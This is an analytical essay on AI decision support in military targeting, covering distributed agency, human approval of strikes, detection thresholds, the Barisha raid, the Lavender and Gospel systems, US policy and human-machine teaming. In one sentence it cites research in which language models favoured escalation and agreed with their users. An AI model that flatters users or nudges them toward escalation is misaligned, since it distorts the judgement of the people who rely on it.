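Distributed agency is the view that the capacity to act is spread across people and machines. Bode gives the fullest argument for it in the military literature. She begins by rejecting the idea of a hierarchy in which a person uses a subordinate machine. She argues that giving a machine a task changes the work left for people. An analyst who no longer searches the imagery, for example, must monitor the machine that does, and people are known to be poor at staying vigilant. Her argument challenges British and American documents, which tend to assume that people and machines have fixed strengths and that planners can give each the tasks it does best. Bode concludes that people and software share cognitive work, so the machine does more than carry out physical tasks for them.

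The next premise comes from actor-network theory, a school of social research that studies people and objects alike as participants in events. It uses the term "actant" for anyone or anything that takes part in a process. Bode adds that agency lies in the relations between participants and in what they do together. A ranked list affects an officer who has an hour to study it differently from one who has ten seconds, so nobody can tell from the software's specification what influence the list will have.

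The last premise is that the machine's contribution is partly human. Engineers chose what the system would detect, people labelled its training data, and some of those choices reflected values. If these premises are right, agency arises from the people and machines together and shifts with the situation.

Bode represents the shifts in agency as a spectrum, from practices that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more room for machine agency. She proposes that armed forces plot their own practices on it and track how they move. Automation bias, too much data, too little time and the ambition to fight at machine speed push practices towards the machine end. A headquarters also contains many pairings of people and machines at once, and the output of some feeds into others. Bode suggests that a shift towards machine agency may matter less in data processing than in nominating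 targets.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, apply the idea of distributed agency to US, Ukrainian and Israeli systems and link it to legal, ethical and security risks. They warn that militaries assume people will remain the final decision-makers, although in some situations those people may contribute little critical thought. They also distrust the word "support" because it presupposes that the software strengthens the human role. They concede that, without privileged access, it is hard to establish what such a system did in a particular use of force.

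The argument makes a good case that causal influence is distributed, but a weaker case for the other senses, partly because the meaning of "agency" changes. An actant needs only to take part, which is the loosest form of causal influence. Bode's working definition of human agency also involves making choices through reason, and her discussion of moral agency includes keeping responsibility for one's actions. By June 2026 she was defining human agency as an "intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which she led, calls for the capacity to understand and foresee what a system does, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects its use. It is hard to say what share of these capacities software would have. Bode is concerned that the law still addresses people whose actual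 influence may have shrunk, but none of this commits her to the view that authority has passed to machines.

The single line also leaves out cases where the machine and the person both gain agency, as when a detector finds an unseen vehicle and gives the commander a choice that did not exist before. The spectrum probably works better for one function at a time, such as deciding which objects get a second look, than for a whole headquarters. If a machine's behaviour reflects its designers' choices, some of what looks like machine agency is human agency exercised years earlier by people who never enter the headquarters.

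The debate is still open. *Who acts?* (2026), a conference paper, argues that work on military AI has not theorised agency enough. Like Bode, it proposes treating agency as something people and AI systems jointly constitute.

### A ship's bridge and a voting board

The idea that thinking can be spread across people and equipment is older than the current software. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported the bearings by telephone. A recorder wrote them in a log, and a plotter drew each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship lay where the lines crossed, and the crew repeated the procedure every few minutes. No single person calculated the position, and drawing lines on the chart with a plotting tool replaced some of the mathematics.

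Hutchins called this distributed cognition and argued that the crew and instruments together had abilities that no member had alone. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the crew had to correct each bearing by hand. After dozens of attempts, they settled into a new way of dividing the arithmetic that nobody had designed.

A headquarters that turns a sensor reading into a label, a map symbol and then a target folder works in a broadly similar way. But Hutchins's theory concerns how information is processed. His ship still had a captain, who would have been accountable if it had run aground, so cognition can be thoroughly distributed while authority stays with one officer.

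According to List and Pettit, whether a group is an agent in its own right depends on its ability, as a whole, to form consistent judgements and aims and act on them. This can be difficult. For example, a board of three officers might vote on a proposed strike, having agreed that it should go ahead only if the building is a military objective and the expected harm to civilians is acceptable.

| | Military objective? | Harm acceptable? | Strike? |
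|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To act consistently, the board needs a procedure that sometimes overrides the majority. It might vote only on the two conditions and accept the conclusion that follows, in which case it would strike even though two of its three members oppose the strike. List and Pettit cite results like this as a reason to treat some groups as agents whose views do not simply reduce to their members' views.

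Armed forces seldom decide by vote, and where a unit adopts its commander's opinion, calling the unit a group agent adds little. A large headquarters with boards, deputies and standing procedures is a better candidate for group agency, and was one before it had AI. Software can change what such a group concludes without being a member of it. If Officer A concludes from a model's label that the building is not a military objective, the majority on that question reverses, and a board that votes on the conditions refuses the strike.

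Peter Layton goes further in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025). He argues that people and AI think in fundamentally different ways and that a team shares both kinds of thinking, so its agency is "the sum of human and artificial intelligence". He concludes that human-machine teams are "truly new actors" in war. He expects them to favour wearing down enemy troops and equipment, which software can count, over surprising an enemy commander. He offers a possible example in Ukraine's turn to positional fighting in 2023, when its Delta system was spreading through the army, but calls the link unprovable.

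The prediction about attrition is worth taking seriously, but it does not require a new actor, since staffs have chased measurable results without AI. Layton infers a new actor from a new way of thinking without showing why one follows from the other. By List and Pettit's standard, the team would need aims of its own, and an analyst and a detection model paired for one shift have none apart from those of the headquarters, which was already an actor. The term "sum" is also hard to reconcile with Bode's account, in which agency depends on relations and cannot be added up from separate parts. She partly agrees with Layton's conclusion, though, and advises armed forces to recognise human-machine teams as new entities.

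### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) offers a rival account in which the roles stay separate. According to a summary from Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, a decision has four parts: data about the situation, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgement about what to do given goals and values, and an action. Machine learning makes prediction easier. When one input to a task becomes easier to get, the inputs used with it become more valuable, as cheap printers raise the demand for paper. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect greater reliance on AI to make people more important in war, because people provide judgement, which includes the commander's intentions, the rules of engagement and moral leadership.

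A simplified calculation shows the division. Let *p* be the probability, according to the software, that a vehicle carries fighters. Let *B* be the benefit of stopping them and *C* the cost of hitting civilians by mistake. On these terms alone, a strike is better than holding fire only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a successful one is good, the commander needs a probability above 0.9 that the target is correctly identified. If the two weigh the same, the threshold is 0.5. With an estimate of 0.7, the commander would therefore hold fire in the first case and strike in the second, and improving the detector would not help determine which weighting is right. The law of war limits how commanders may weigh these outcomes, and real orders do not contain this formula.

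The same inequality complicates Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that AI makes human judgement more important in war. As *p* approaches 0 or 1, most reasonable weightings lead to the same choice, so better prediction can leave less to human judgement within a single decision. Their argument works better across a whole force, because when predictions are easy to produce, commanders have many more possible actions to consider, and somebody has to decide which are worth taking. Wartime data are also poor enough that confident estimates may be wrong.

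Critics object that people have already made judgements by the time the software produces a prediction. Somebody chose whether the model would look for vehicles, armed men or civilians, and set the confidence threshold at which a box appears on the screen. That threshold trades missed targets against false alarms, much as *C* and *B* do. Downey considers it contentious to describe prediction as merely filling in information for a given aim, and his account of Israeli targeting concentrates on how users can adjust such thresholds to widen the pool of targets. Manson makes a related point in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), saying that the difficult question is now what job to give the AI, and that a person has to answer it.

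Goldfarb and Lindsay can reply that they already say people must specify what the system should maximise. The objection still leaves a gap in their account, because the person who chose the categories may have been a contractor, and the commander who answers for the strike may never learn what the contractor chose. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* describes the difficulty in terms of "choice architecture", the number and variety of options a person sees. If a system has selected the options, someone can have full control over an action and still not own the reasoning behind it.

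Language models blur the boundary further. Goldfarb and Lindsay limited their claim to narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular kind of task. An officer can now ask a general model to rank three courses of action, and the ranking will depend on some weighting of casualties against time, even if nobody specified one. A staff that accepts the ranking also accepts a weighting that came from the model's training. Manson mentions research in which models tended to favour escalation and agree with the user. Judgement may be as valuable as Goldfarb and Lindsay think, but that does not guarantee that the commander exercises it, and they acknowledge that sound judgement may be scarce in war.

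### The Barisha strike

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound in the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, was hiding. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) writes that most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Shabibi credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's part in the raid.

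The vehicle was a van carrying three men. The strikes killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand and later part of the arm. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. A non-profit that represents him has receipts showing he was taking olives to a press in the preceding days. The US military maintained that the men were enemy combatants.

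NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the sequence from a redacted military report. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had just fought. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead. The Americans watched it travel 165 metres without trying to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit the van as it kept moving. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot took a second explosion as a sign of weapons on board, and US forces fired again as the men fled. The report could not establish what had exploded.

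| Participant | Causal influence | Goal-directed action | Answerable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Reportedly drew attention to the van; effect on the deaths unknown | Very little: it labelled an object | None |
| Model's builders | Earlier and indirect, through what they trained it to find | Yes, but aimed at detection in general | None over the strike |
| Ground commander | Called in the attack | Yes, to protect the troops and complete the raid | Yes, within limits set by superiors |
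| Aircrew | Fired the warning shots and the strikes | Yes, in carrying out the attack | Limited to their own conduct |
| Men in the van | Their route and speed | Yes; by Barakat's account, to get home | None |
| US Central Command | Ran the operation | Yes, as an organisation | Yes, for the operation and its review |

The software's influence is less certain than "flagged a vehicle, and a strike followed" suggests. NPR's account of the report does not mention Maven, though the redactions could hide it. The software may have detected the van first and drawn the troops' attention to it, but with soldiers further up the same road, somebody would probably have noticed it soon anyway. Earlier detection could also have left more time to warn the men without gunfire, so speed did not necessarily work against them.

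No public account describes the software classifying the men as hostile. This part of the case fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because the machine detected a vehicle and people judged what it meant. Their judgement was about goal-directed action. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van had "displayed hostile intent". The military's review relied on the men's failure to heed the warning shots, although two or three seconds of continued driving is very weak evidence of intent.

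Distributed agency describes other parts of the night better. The outcome depended on where the cameras pointed, the fight at the intersection moments earlier, the dark road and the use of live fire as a warning. Most of those conditions would have existed without the software. They explain how a van of labourers could look like a threat, but the commander still had the authority to call the strike or hold fire.

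Central Command's later conduct also bears on whether an organisation can hold a view that its members do not fully share. It called the allegations of civilian casualties "not credible", but an analyst whose summary formed part of its report had recommended adding a secret annex to support the description of the men as enemy fighters, if the intelligence allowed. Central Command told NPR it had no record that anyone produced one.

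The duty to answer did not produce much of an answer. The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of the monitoring group Airwars, adds that the reviewers repeatedly cited the lack of metadata, the embedded record of time and place, in photographs of the scene. Social media services routinely remove it. NPR later reported that Central Command was close to finishing a second review meant to settle whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, the military never released the results.

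### The same list from a staff officer

Suppose that on a different night, commanders at two headquarters receive identical lists of twelve vehicles near a raid, with positions, labels and a ranking. Software produced one list, and a captain on the staff wrote the other. The commanders know the same things about the situation, give their lists the same attention and approve the same strike.

In both headquarters, the list has the same causal influence, the commander has the same authority and duty to take care, and any civilians in the vehicles face the same danger. If the software made the decision in one headquarters, then by the same reasoning the captain made it in the other.

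The captain, however, wrote the list for a purpose and could have left a vehicle off because something about it seemed wrong. If the detection model leaves one off, the vehicle may only have been partly hidden. Even when the two lists match, then, they are slightly different evidence, and a commander who knows where each came from should ask different questions about them. The captain can also say "I wasn't sure about number seven" without being asked. The captain is accountable for careless or dishonest work, although the commander is still accountable for the strike. The engineers and contractors behind the software may owe duties to the Pentagon, but they are not in the chain of command.

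If the captain copies the software's list, signs it and passes it on unread, the commander again has a named officer who must answer for the list, but the captain has added no judgement. The commander's own signature could also add none if the commander approves the list without assessing it.

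## When approving a recommendation counts as deciding

US Central Command, which ran the air campaign against Iran, says that people make the final decision about what to strike. That addresses the fear that software picks and attacks targets alone, but it doesn't explain what the person who approves a strike contributes to the decision.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer giving his own views, argues in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that software sorts and ranks information, but analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and a commander makes the final decision. Under the Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, commanders decide both whether to approve and how much risk is acceptable. Fecteau still sees a danger in machine recommendations because he thinks their air of certainty encourages agreement,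 so that people "increasingly validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

Critics raised a similar concern at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They and the command could both be right, because a person can approve every strike and still have very little control over the decisions.

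### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if the system's output has no effect until a person approves it. A human is on the loop if the system goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can approve or stop the individual action, the human is out of the loop. The easiest way to tell the first two apart is by what happens when the person does nothing, because of the two, the action goes ahead only with a human on the loop.

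These terms come mostly from debates about weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the Pentagon defines its categories of autonomous weapon mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which puts a human in the loop. An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can halt it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further intervention once someone activates it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate such categories.

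A headquarters is harder to classify because its software does several jobs, and people have a different role in each. When a detection model scans a satellite image, an analyst may review every object it marks, but nobody reviews the thousands of objects it doesn't mark, so the human is out of the loop for those. If the platform updates a shared map automatically and an analyst can delete mistakes, the human is on the loop. The officer who orders the strike is in the loop, and people who say "there is a human in the loop" usually mean only this last step.

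Screen design can also blur the difference. An officer might receive fifty targets with every box already ticked and one button that approves them all. The officer is formally in the loop, because nothing happens until someone presses the button. But the officer has only a veto over each target, because a target that gets no attention is approved with the rest.

### What the argument from approval assumes

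A person who approves a strike recommended by an AI decides on it only if they have the relevant information, enough time to consider it and a real option to refuse. They must also understand the basis for the recommendation and have the authority to approve it. Defenders of AI targeting often argue that a person decided because a person approved the strike, but this follows only if the approval met these conditions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly argues that the law of war presupposes decision-makers with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement.

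Information is the premise that software affects most directly. An approver usually sees what the system displays, perhaps an image, a label and a score, while evidence against the label may be in a report that nobody attached. Human Rights Watch argues that such a person applies the law to a representation of the situation that they cannot test. Commanders have always relied on summaries and don't have to read every intercept, but they can ask the officer who wrote a summary what it leaves out. An approver who works from a screen needs some equivalent, at least access to the underlying evidence and to somebody who knows it.

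Even a complete folder is of little use to an approver who has no time to read it. The enemy can cause the hurry, as with the mobile Scud launchers Fecteau recalls from the 1991 Gulf War, which fired and moved before American aircraft could hit them. A force can also speed up its own decisions. In 2025 British forces tried out a digital targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia, and its promoters presented it as a way to shorten the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. These causes can overlap, because a force may speed up to hit launchers before they escape, but a strike on a fixed building seldom has to be approved within a minute.

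A formal right to refuse a recommendation can mean little in practice. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) quotes earlier reporting in which an Israeli analyst who worked with an AI targeting system in Gaza said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". People judged this way have a reason to approve. Officers also have a reason to approve if they must justify each refusal in writing but not each approval, or if a target they reject reappears on a colleague's screen. A headquarters could examine this fairly easily by recording what happens to the approver and to the target after each refusal.

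The approver also needs to understand, at least partly, why the system recommended the target. Human Rights Watch describes several obstacles to this. The model may produce no reasoning that a person can read, and users may not know what data went into it. Sensors, classifiers and interfaces can interact in ways that hide where an error began. Secrecy, poor documentation and lack of training add to the problem. Fitzgerald goes further, regarding human oversight of such systems as an illusion because they operate beyond human cognition.

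Fitzgerald's objection seems too strong as a general claim. An officer can see from a recent photograph that a proposed target is a school without knowing anything about the model that proposed it. For that kind of check, it is enough to know what evidence the system used and how often it is wrong in similar conditions. The objection is stronger when the system identifies a person as a member of an armed group. A photograph can't show membership, and the approver may have only correlations to go on.

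The premise that the officer has authority is the one most likely to be true, and it probably explains much of the argument's appeal. But it can be false, for example when an officer approves a sensitive target that only a higher headquarters may approve. Even when it is true, it establishes only whose decision it was to make, and an officer can have that authority without using any judgement. A judge who signs a search warrant without reading it has issued the warrant and will have to answer for it, but has not judged the evidence.

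In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) define meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override system outputs". Because of the "and/or", someone who can allow an output but cannot understand or challenge it would satisfy the definition as written. Elsewhere, however, they insist that operators must question outputs and know how the system generated them.

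Many approvals failed these conditions long before AI, which shows that those approvals were flawed too, not that the conditions are too demanding. Daniel Hale was an American intelligence analyst whose work supported drone strikes in Afghanistan that relied on the location of mobile phones. A phone's position is weak evidence of who is holding it. Fitzgerald cites a leaked Pentagon report which found that nearly 90 per cent of the people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets, even though people had approved the strikes. Software can worsen the problem by increasing the number of proposals each approver receives.

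### How the choice moves upstream

People make much of the choice before an approver sees anything, when they set the categories, the score threshold and the order of the list. Fitzgerald quotes the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who wrote that values and opinions end up "frozen into codes, electronic thresholds, and computer applications". He also describes how one analyst's decision to tag a person as a security risk can later look like a fact, once the database shows only how many analysts agreed. Annett and Giordano state that early AI surveillance systems have already narrowed the options people perceive before any human review, though they give no figures.

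Suppose a model examines 10,000 vehicles in a day, of which 200 are missile launchers and the rest are civilian lorries. The model gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 and lists only those above a threshold. One officer has ten hours to approve or reject everything on the list. For simplicity, assume the officer correctly identifies every launcher and half of the lorries on the list, however long it is. These numbers are invented.

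| Threshold | Vehicles listed | Launchers | Lorries | Share correct | Time for each | Lorries approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% | 3 minutes | 30 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 180 | 320 | 36% | 72 seconds | 160 |

The approval step is the same in every row, with the same officer using the same screen and equally good at spotting lorries. But as the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the number of lorries approved for attack rises from 5 to 160, nearly half of the 340 approvals. The real result would probably be worse, because an officer can't check as well in 72 seconds as in six minutes.

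Lowering the threshold finds another 90 launchers. It could be sensible if the list is only used to send a drone for a second look, but it is much harder to defend if the list leads straight to strikes. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a large part of the decision that supposedly belongs to the approving officer.

The approver may also misread the list. Only half of the 100 vehicles that score between 0.7 and 0.9 are launchers, so an officer who takes a score of 0.8 to mean an 80 per cent chance would greatly overestimate the odds. The accuracy of the whole list also does not show how accurate the latest additions are. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 300 vehicles, of which only 40, about 13 per cent, are launchers.

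The choice of categories can have a similar effect. If the developers had trained the model to find "possible launch vehicles", and treated any lorry big enough to carry a missile as one, many of its errors would have been scored as correct in testing.

When there isn't time to review every target, the ranking determines which ones get attention. An officer who spends six minutes on each vehicle will reach only 100 of the 500. If the software sorts the vehicles by score, 90 of those 100 will be launchers. If it sorts them by how soon an aircraft can arrive, and arrival time is unrelated to accuracy, the expected number of launchers is 36.

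Different people may make these choices. A contractor might define the categories and a staff officer might adjust the threshold, while the commander's guidance sets the priorities. Public descriptions of Maven do not explain who controls each setting. Any of these choices could be a proper human decision if the person who makes it has the authority and understands the consequences. A commander who sees the table and chooses 0.9 has arguably decided more about the day's strikes than the officer who later presses the button, and some reformers want to make more of these earlier choices deliberate. But a commander who sets a threshold in the morning cannot know that a launcher will park beside a clinic in the afternoon, so someone still has to look at each case.

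### Dividing a day by a thousand

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. One person approving 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each.

The number of strikes alone does not prove that review was superficial, because a large headquarters could have enough staff to spend a full hour on each target. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours of work. To finish in 24 hours, a headquarters would need seven people working at all times, or 14 people on 12-hour shifts. At an hour for each target, it would need 42 people at a time, or 84 in two shifts.

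The reduction in staff is more worrying. CSET's 2024 report on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven with one of more than 2,000. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, they would have about 14 minutes of combined working time for everything they did on each target. The larger cell would have 24 hours. Much of that time would have gone on finding and copying data, and cutting that work is no loss. But the larger cell also gave more people a chance to notice that something was wrong. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who act as checks on one another.

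All of these divisions assume that review happens on the day of the strike, but staffs prepare most targets for the opening day of a planned war well in advance, sometimes years ahead. An approver may take 30 seconds to confirm a folder that a lawyer spent an afternoon on. For such targets, how long the approver takes matters less than when somebody last checked that the building was still what the folder described, as the strike on the school in Minab suggests.

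Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the sites on a target list change their use each year. If analysts last checked 1,000 targets six months ago, about 10 will be out of date. If they last checked five years ago, about 96 will be. An approver who sees a complete and well-written folder cannot tell the difference unless it shows the date of the last check. Giving the approver ten minutes instead of one would help only if that time included a look at recent imagery.

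### Lavender and the Gospel

The most disputed case of human approval comes from Gaza, where Israel's Gospel system has proposed buildings and other structures as targets and its Lavender system has identified people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 in a day. The analyst Fitzgerald quotes compared the work to a factory and said there was "no time to delve deep into the target".

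In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on the Lavender system, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. Human Rights Watch relates that officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before a strike. In many cases they only confirmed that the target was male, and one officer said he added nothing except a rubber stamp.

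If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. Checking whether a target was a man could catch a wrongly marked woman, but not a man with no connection to an armed group. Giving the officers ten minutes for the same check would have made no difference. One person would need about 206 hours to check all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each.

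Abraham's sources also said that the threshold moved, and that the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative. This is a real case of what the invented table shows, except that the categories changed along with the length of the list.

The Israeli army denied the central claims, telling the *Guardian* in 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The army and the officers therefore disagree mainly about what the human review involved.

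Outsiders have established little since then. Human Rights Watch studied four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. But in June 2026 it still cited *+972* for the 20-second reviews and the known errors, and described both as reported. The officers are anonymous, and there is no public log of review times. Their accounts are detailed and agree on important points, which makes them hard to dismiss, but nobody outside the army can say how typical the 20-second review was.

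If the officers' account is right, the reviewers approved strikes without deciding much. They lacked the time and probably the information, and they did not check for the error that mattered most. Somebody else had already made the important decision by accepting a list with a known error rate of about one in ten for use against thousands of people. Saying that "a human approved every strike" draws attention away from that earlier, grave human decision.

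### What Directive 3000.09 requires

When American officials discuss human judgement in the use of force, they usually refer to the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, describes this wording as one of three formulas that Australia's coalition partners use.

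Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. The quoted clause is about design, so a weapon could comply with it even if a particular operator never used the judgement the design allowed. Another part of the directive requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Neither part specifies how much judgement is appropriate. That lets the Pentagon treat a missile defence battery differently from a drone that hunts people, but it also makes a breach difficult to prove.

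A larger limitation is that the directive governs weapons. Software that recommends a target to an officer does not itself engage the target, so it falls largely outside the policy. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would change this by requiring the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and weaponeering, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Clark calls that a "big change", which suggests that the present directive covers little of this software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

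The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different text in June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies.

The status of Directive 3000.09 is a little confusing. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement, but the memo does not seem to have repealed the directive. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, still described the 2023 directive as core policy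 and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a quick revision limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest available.

### The reasonable commander

The law of war applies to decision support whether or not the directive does, because it places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and they must refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

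Lawyers commonly assess that second judgement by the standard of the reasonable commander. In an influential version of the standard, from the 2003 case against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Commanders are therefore expected to use the information available at the time, but they are not judged by what investigators discover later.

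An error rate can be part of that information. In the lorry example, a commander who knows that only 36 per cent of the listed vehicles are launchers could hardly call it reasonable to strike one just because it is on the list. A commander who never asked for the figure may be in no better position if the staff could have supplied it in a few minutes. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. The armed forces would have to get that information from the supplier before the war, because an officer cannot produce test results during a night's operations.

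Which precautions are feasible depends partly on how much time a commander has. A commander under missile attack can do less checking than one who is planning next week's strikes. Human Rights Watch argues that a force should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse if it chose a method that left too little time to verify targets. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, and a government could reply that speed also protects its own troops. Human Rights Watch's argument is strongest for fixed targets, where a delay does the attacker little harm.

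The reasonable commander test does not directly establish whether anyone exercised judgement. An officer who approves a strike without reading the folder could still pass the test on civilian harm if a careful commander with the same information would have approved it too. The separate duty to verify the target is harder to satisfy without reading the folder, because it concerns what the attacker did before the strike, but a court would need records of the review to enforce it.

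The standard could also weaken as practice changes. Courts and military lawyers look partly to what competent commanders normally do. If most commanders come to accept a ranked list after a short look, that may begin to seem reasonable. Human Rights Watch fears this kind of drift, in which states gradually accept less human judgement and treat a probability as if it were a legal assessment.

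## Whether human-machine teams decide better than people or machines alone

Accepting less human judgement in each decision might be defensible if people and software together decided better than people alone. Defence officials often say they do. The claim has a modest version and a demanding one, and most published military results do not properly test either.

### Augmentation and complementarity

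In the modest version, augmentation, people with the software do better than people without it. In the demanding version, complementarity, the team does better than whichever of its two parts is better alone. If *E* is the share of cases each gets wrong on the same set of problems, then:

augmentation: *E*(team) < *E*(people)

complementarity: *E*(team) < the smaller of *E*(people) and *E*(machine)

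*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity similarly and adds that the team's answer may differ from what either member first proposed. Other researchers call complementarity "synergy".

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) discuss in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, shows the difference between augmentation and complementarity. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the software 73 per cent, and people using the software 69 per cent. This is augmentation, because people did better with the software than without it, but not complementarity, because the software did better by itself. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the software 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent,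 which meets both conditions.

A team can beat both of its members only if they make mistakes on different cases. If the errors in the bird task were independent, both members would be wrong on about 5 per cent of pictures (0.19 × 0.27), so a person who always knew which to believe could reach 95 per cent accuracy. The same calculation for the hotel reviews gives 88 per cent. On these assumptions, the bird-watchers got most of the possible gain, while the review-readers ended up less accurate than the software they were correcting. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that there is a threshold beyond which no method of weighing two answers by confidence can beat the better member. The result applies equally to two people, so a second officer who makes the same mistakes as the first is also a weak check.

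If law or policy requires a person to decide, augmentation is the right test of whether a headquarters should use the software. Complementarity matters when someone claims that the person improves on what the machine would have done, a common argument for keeping people involved. To test both conditions, an experiment has to measure the people alone, the machine alone and the team.

### The DASH experiments of 2025

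The best-known military tests are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event in Las Vegas, developers built small programs for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during an operation.

The April 2025 round brought American and Canadian operators together with developers from companies and the Air Force. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the programme, said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", but he gave no figures.

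DASH 2 followed that summer. Six industry teams and one military team built tools for "match effectors", the step of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. The developers watched crews do the job unaided, then designed and tested their tools over several rounds. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools on speed, quantity and quality. The 711th Human Performance Wing also collected data on workload and teamwork.

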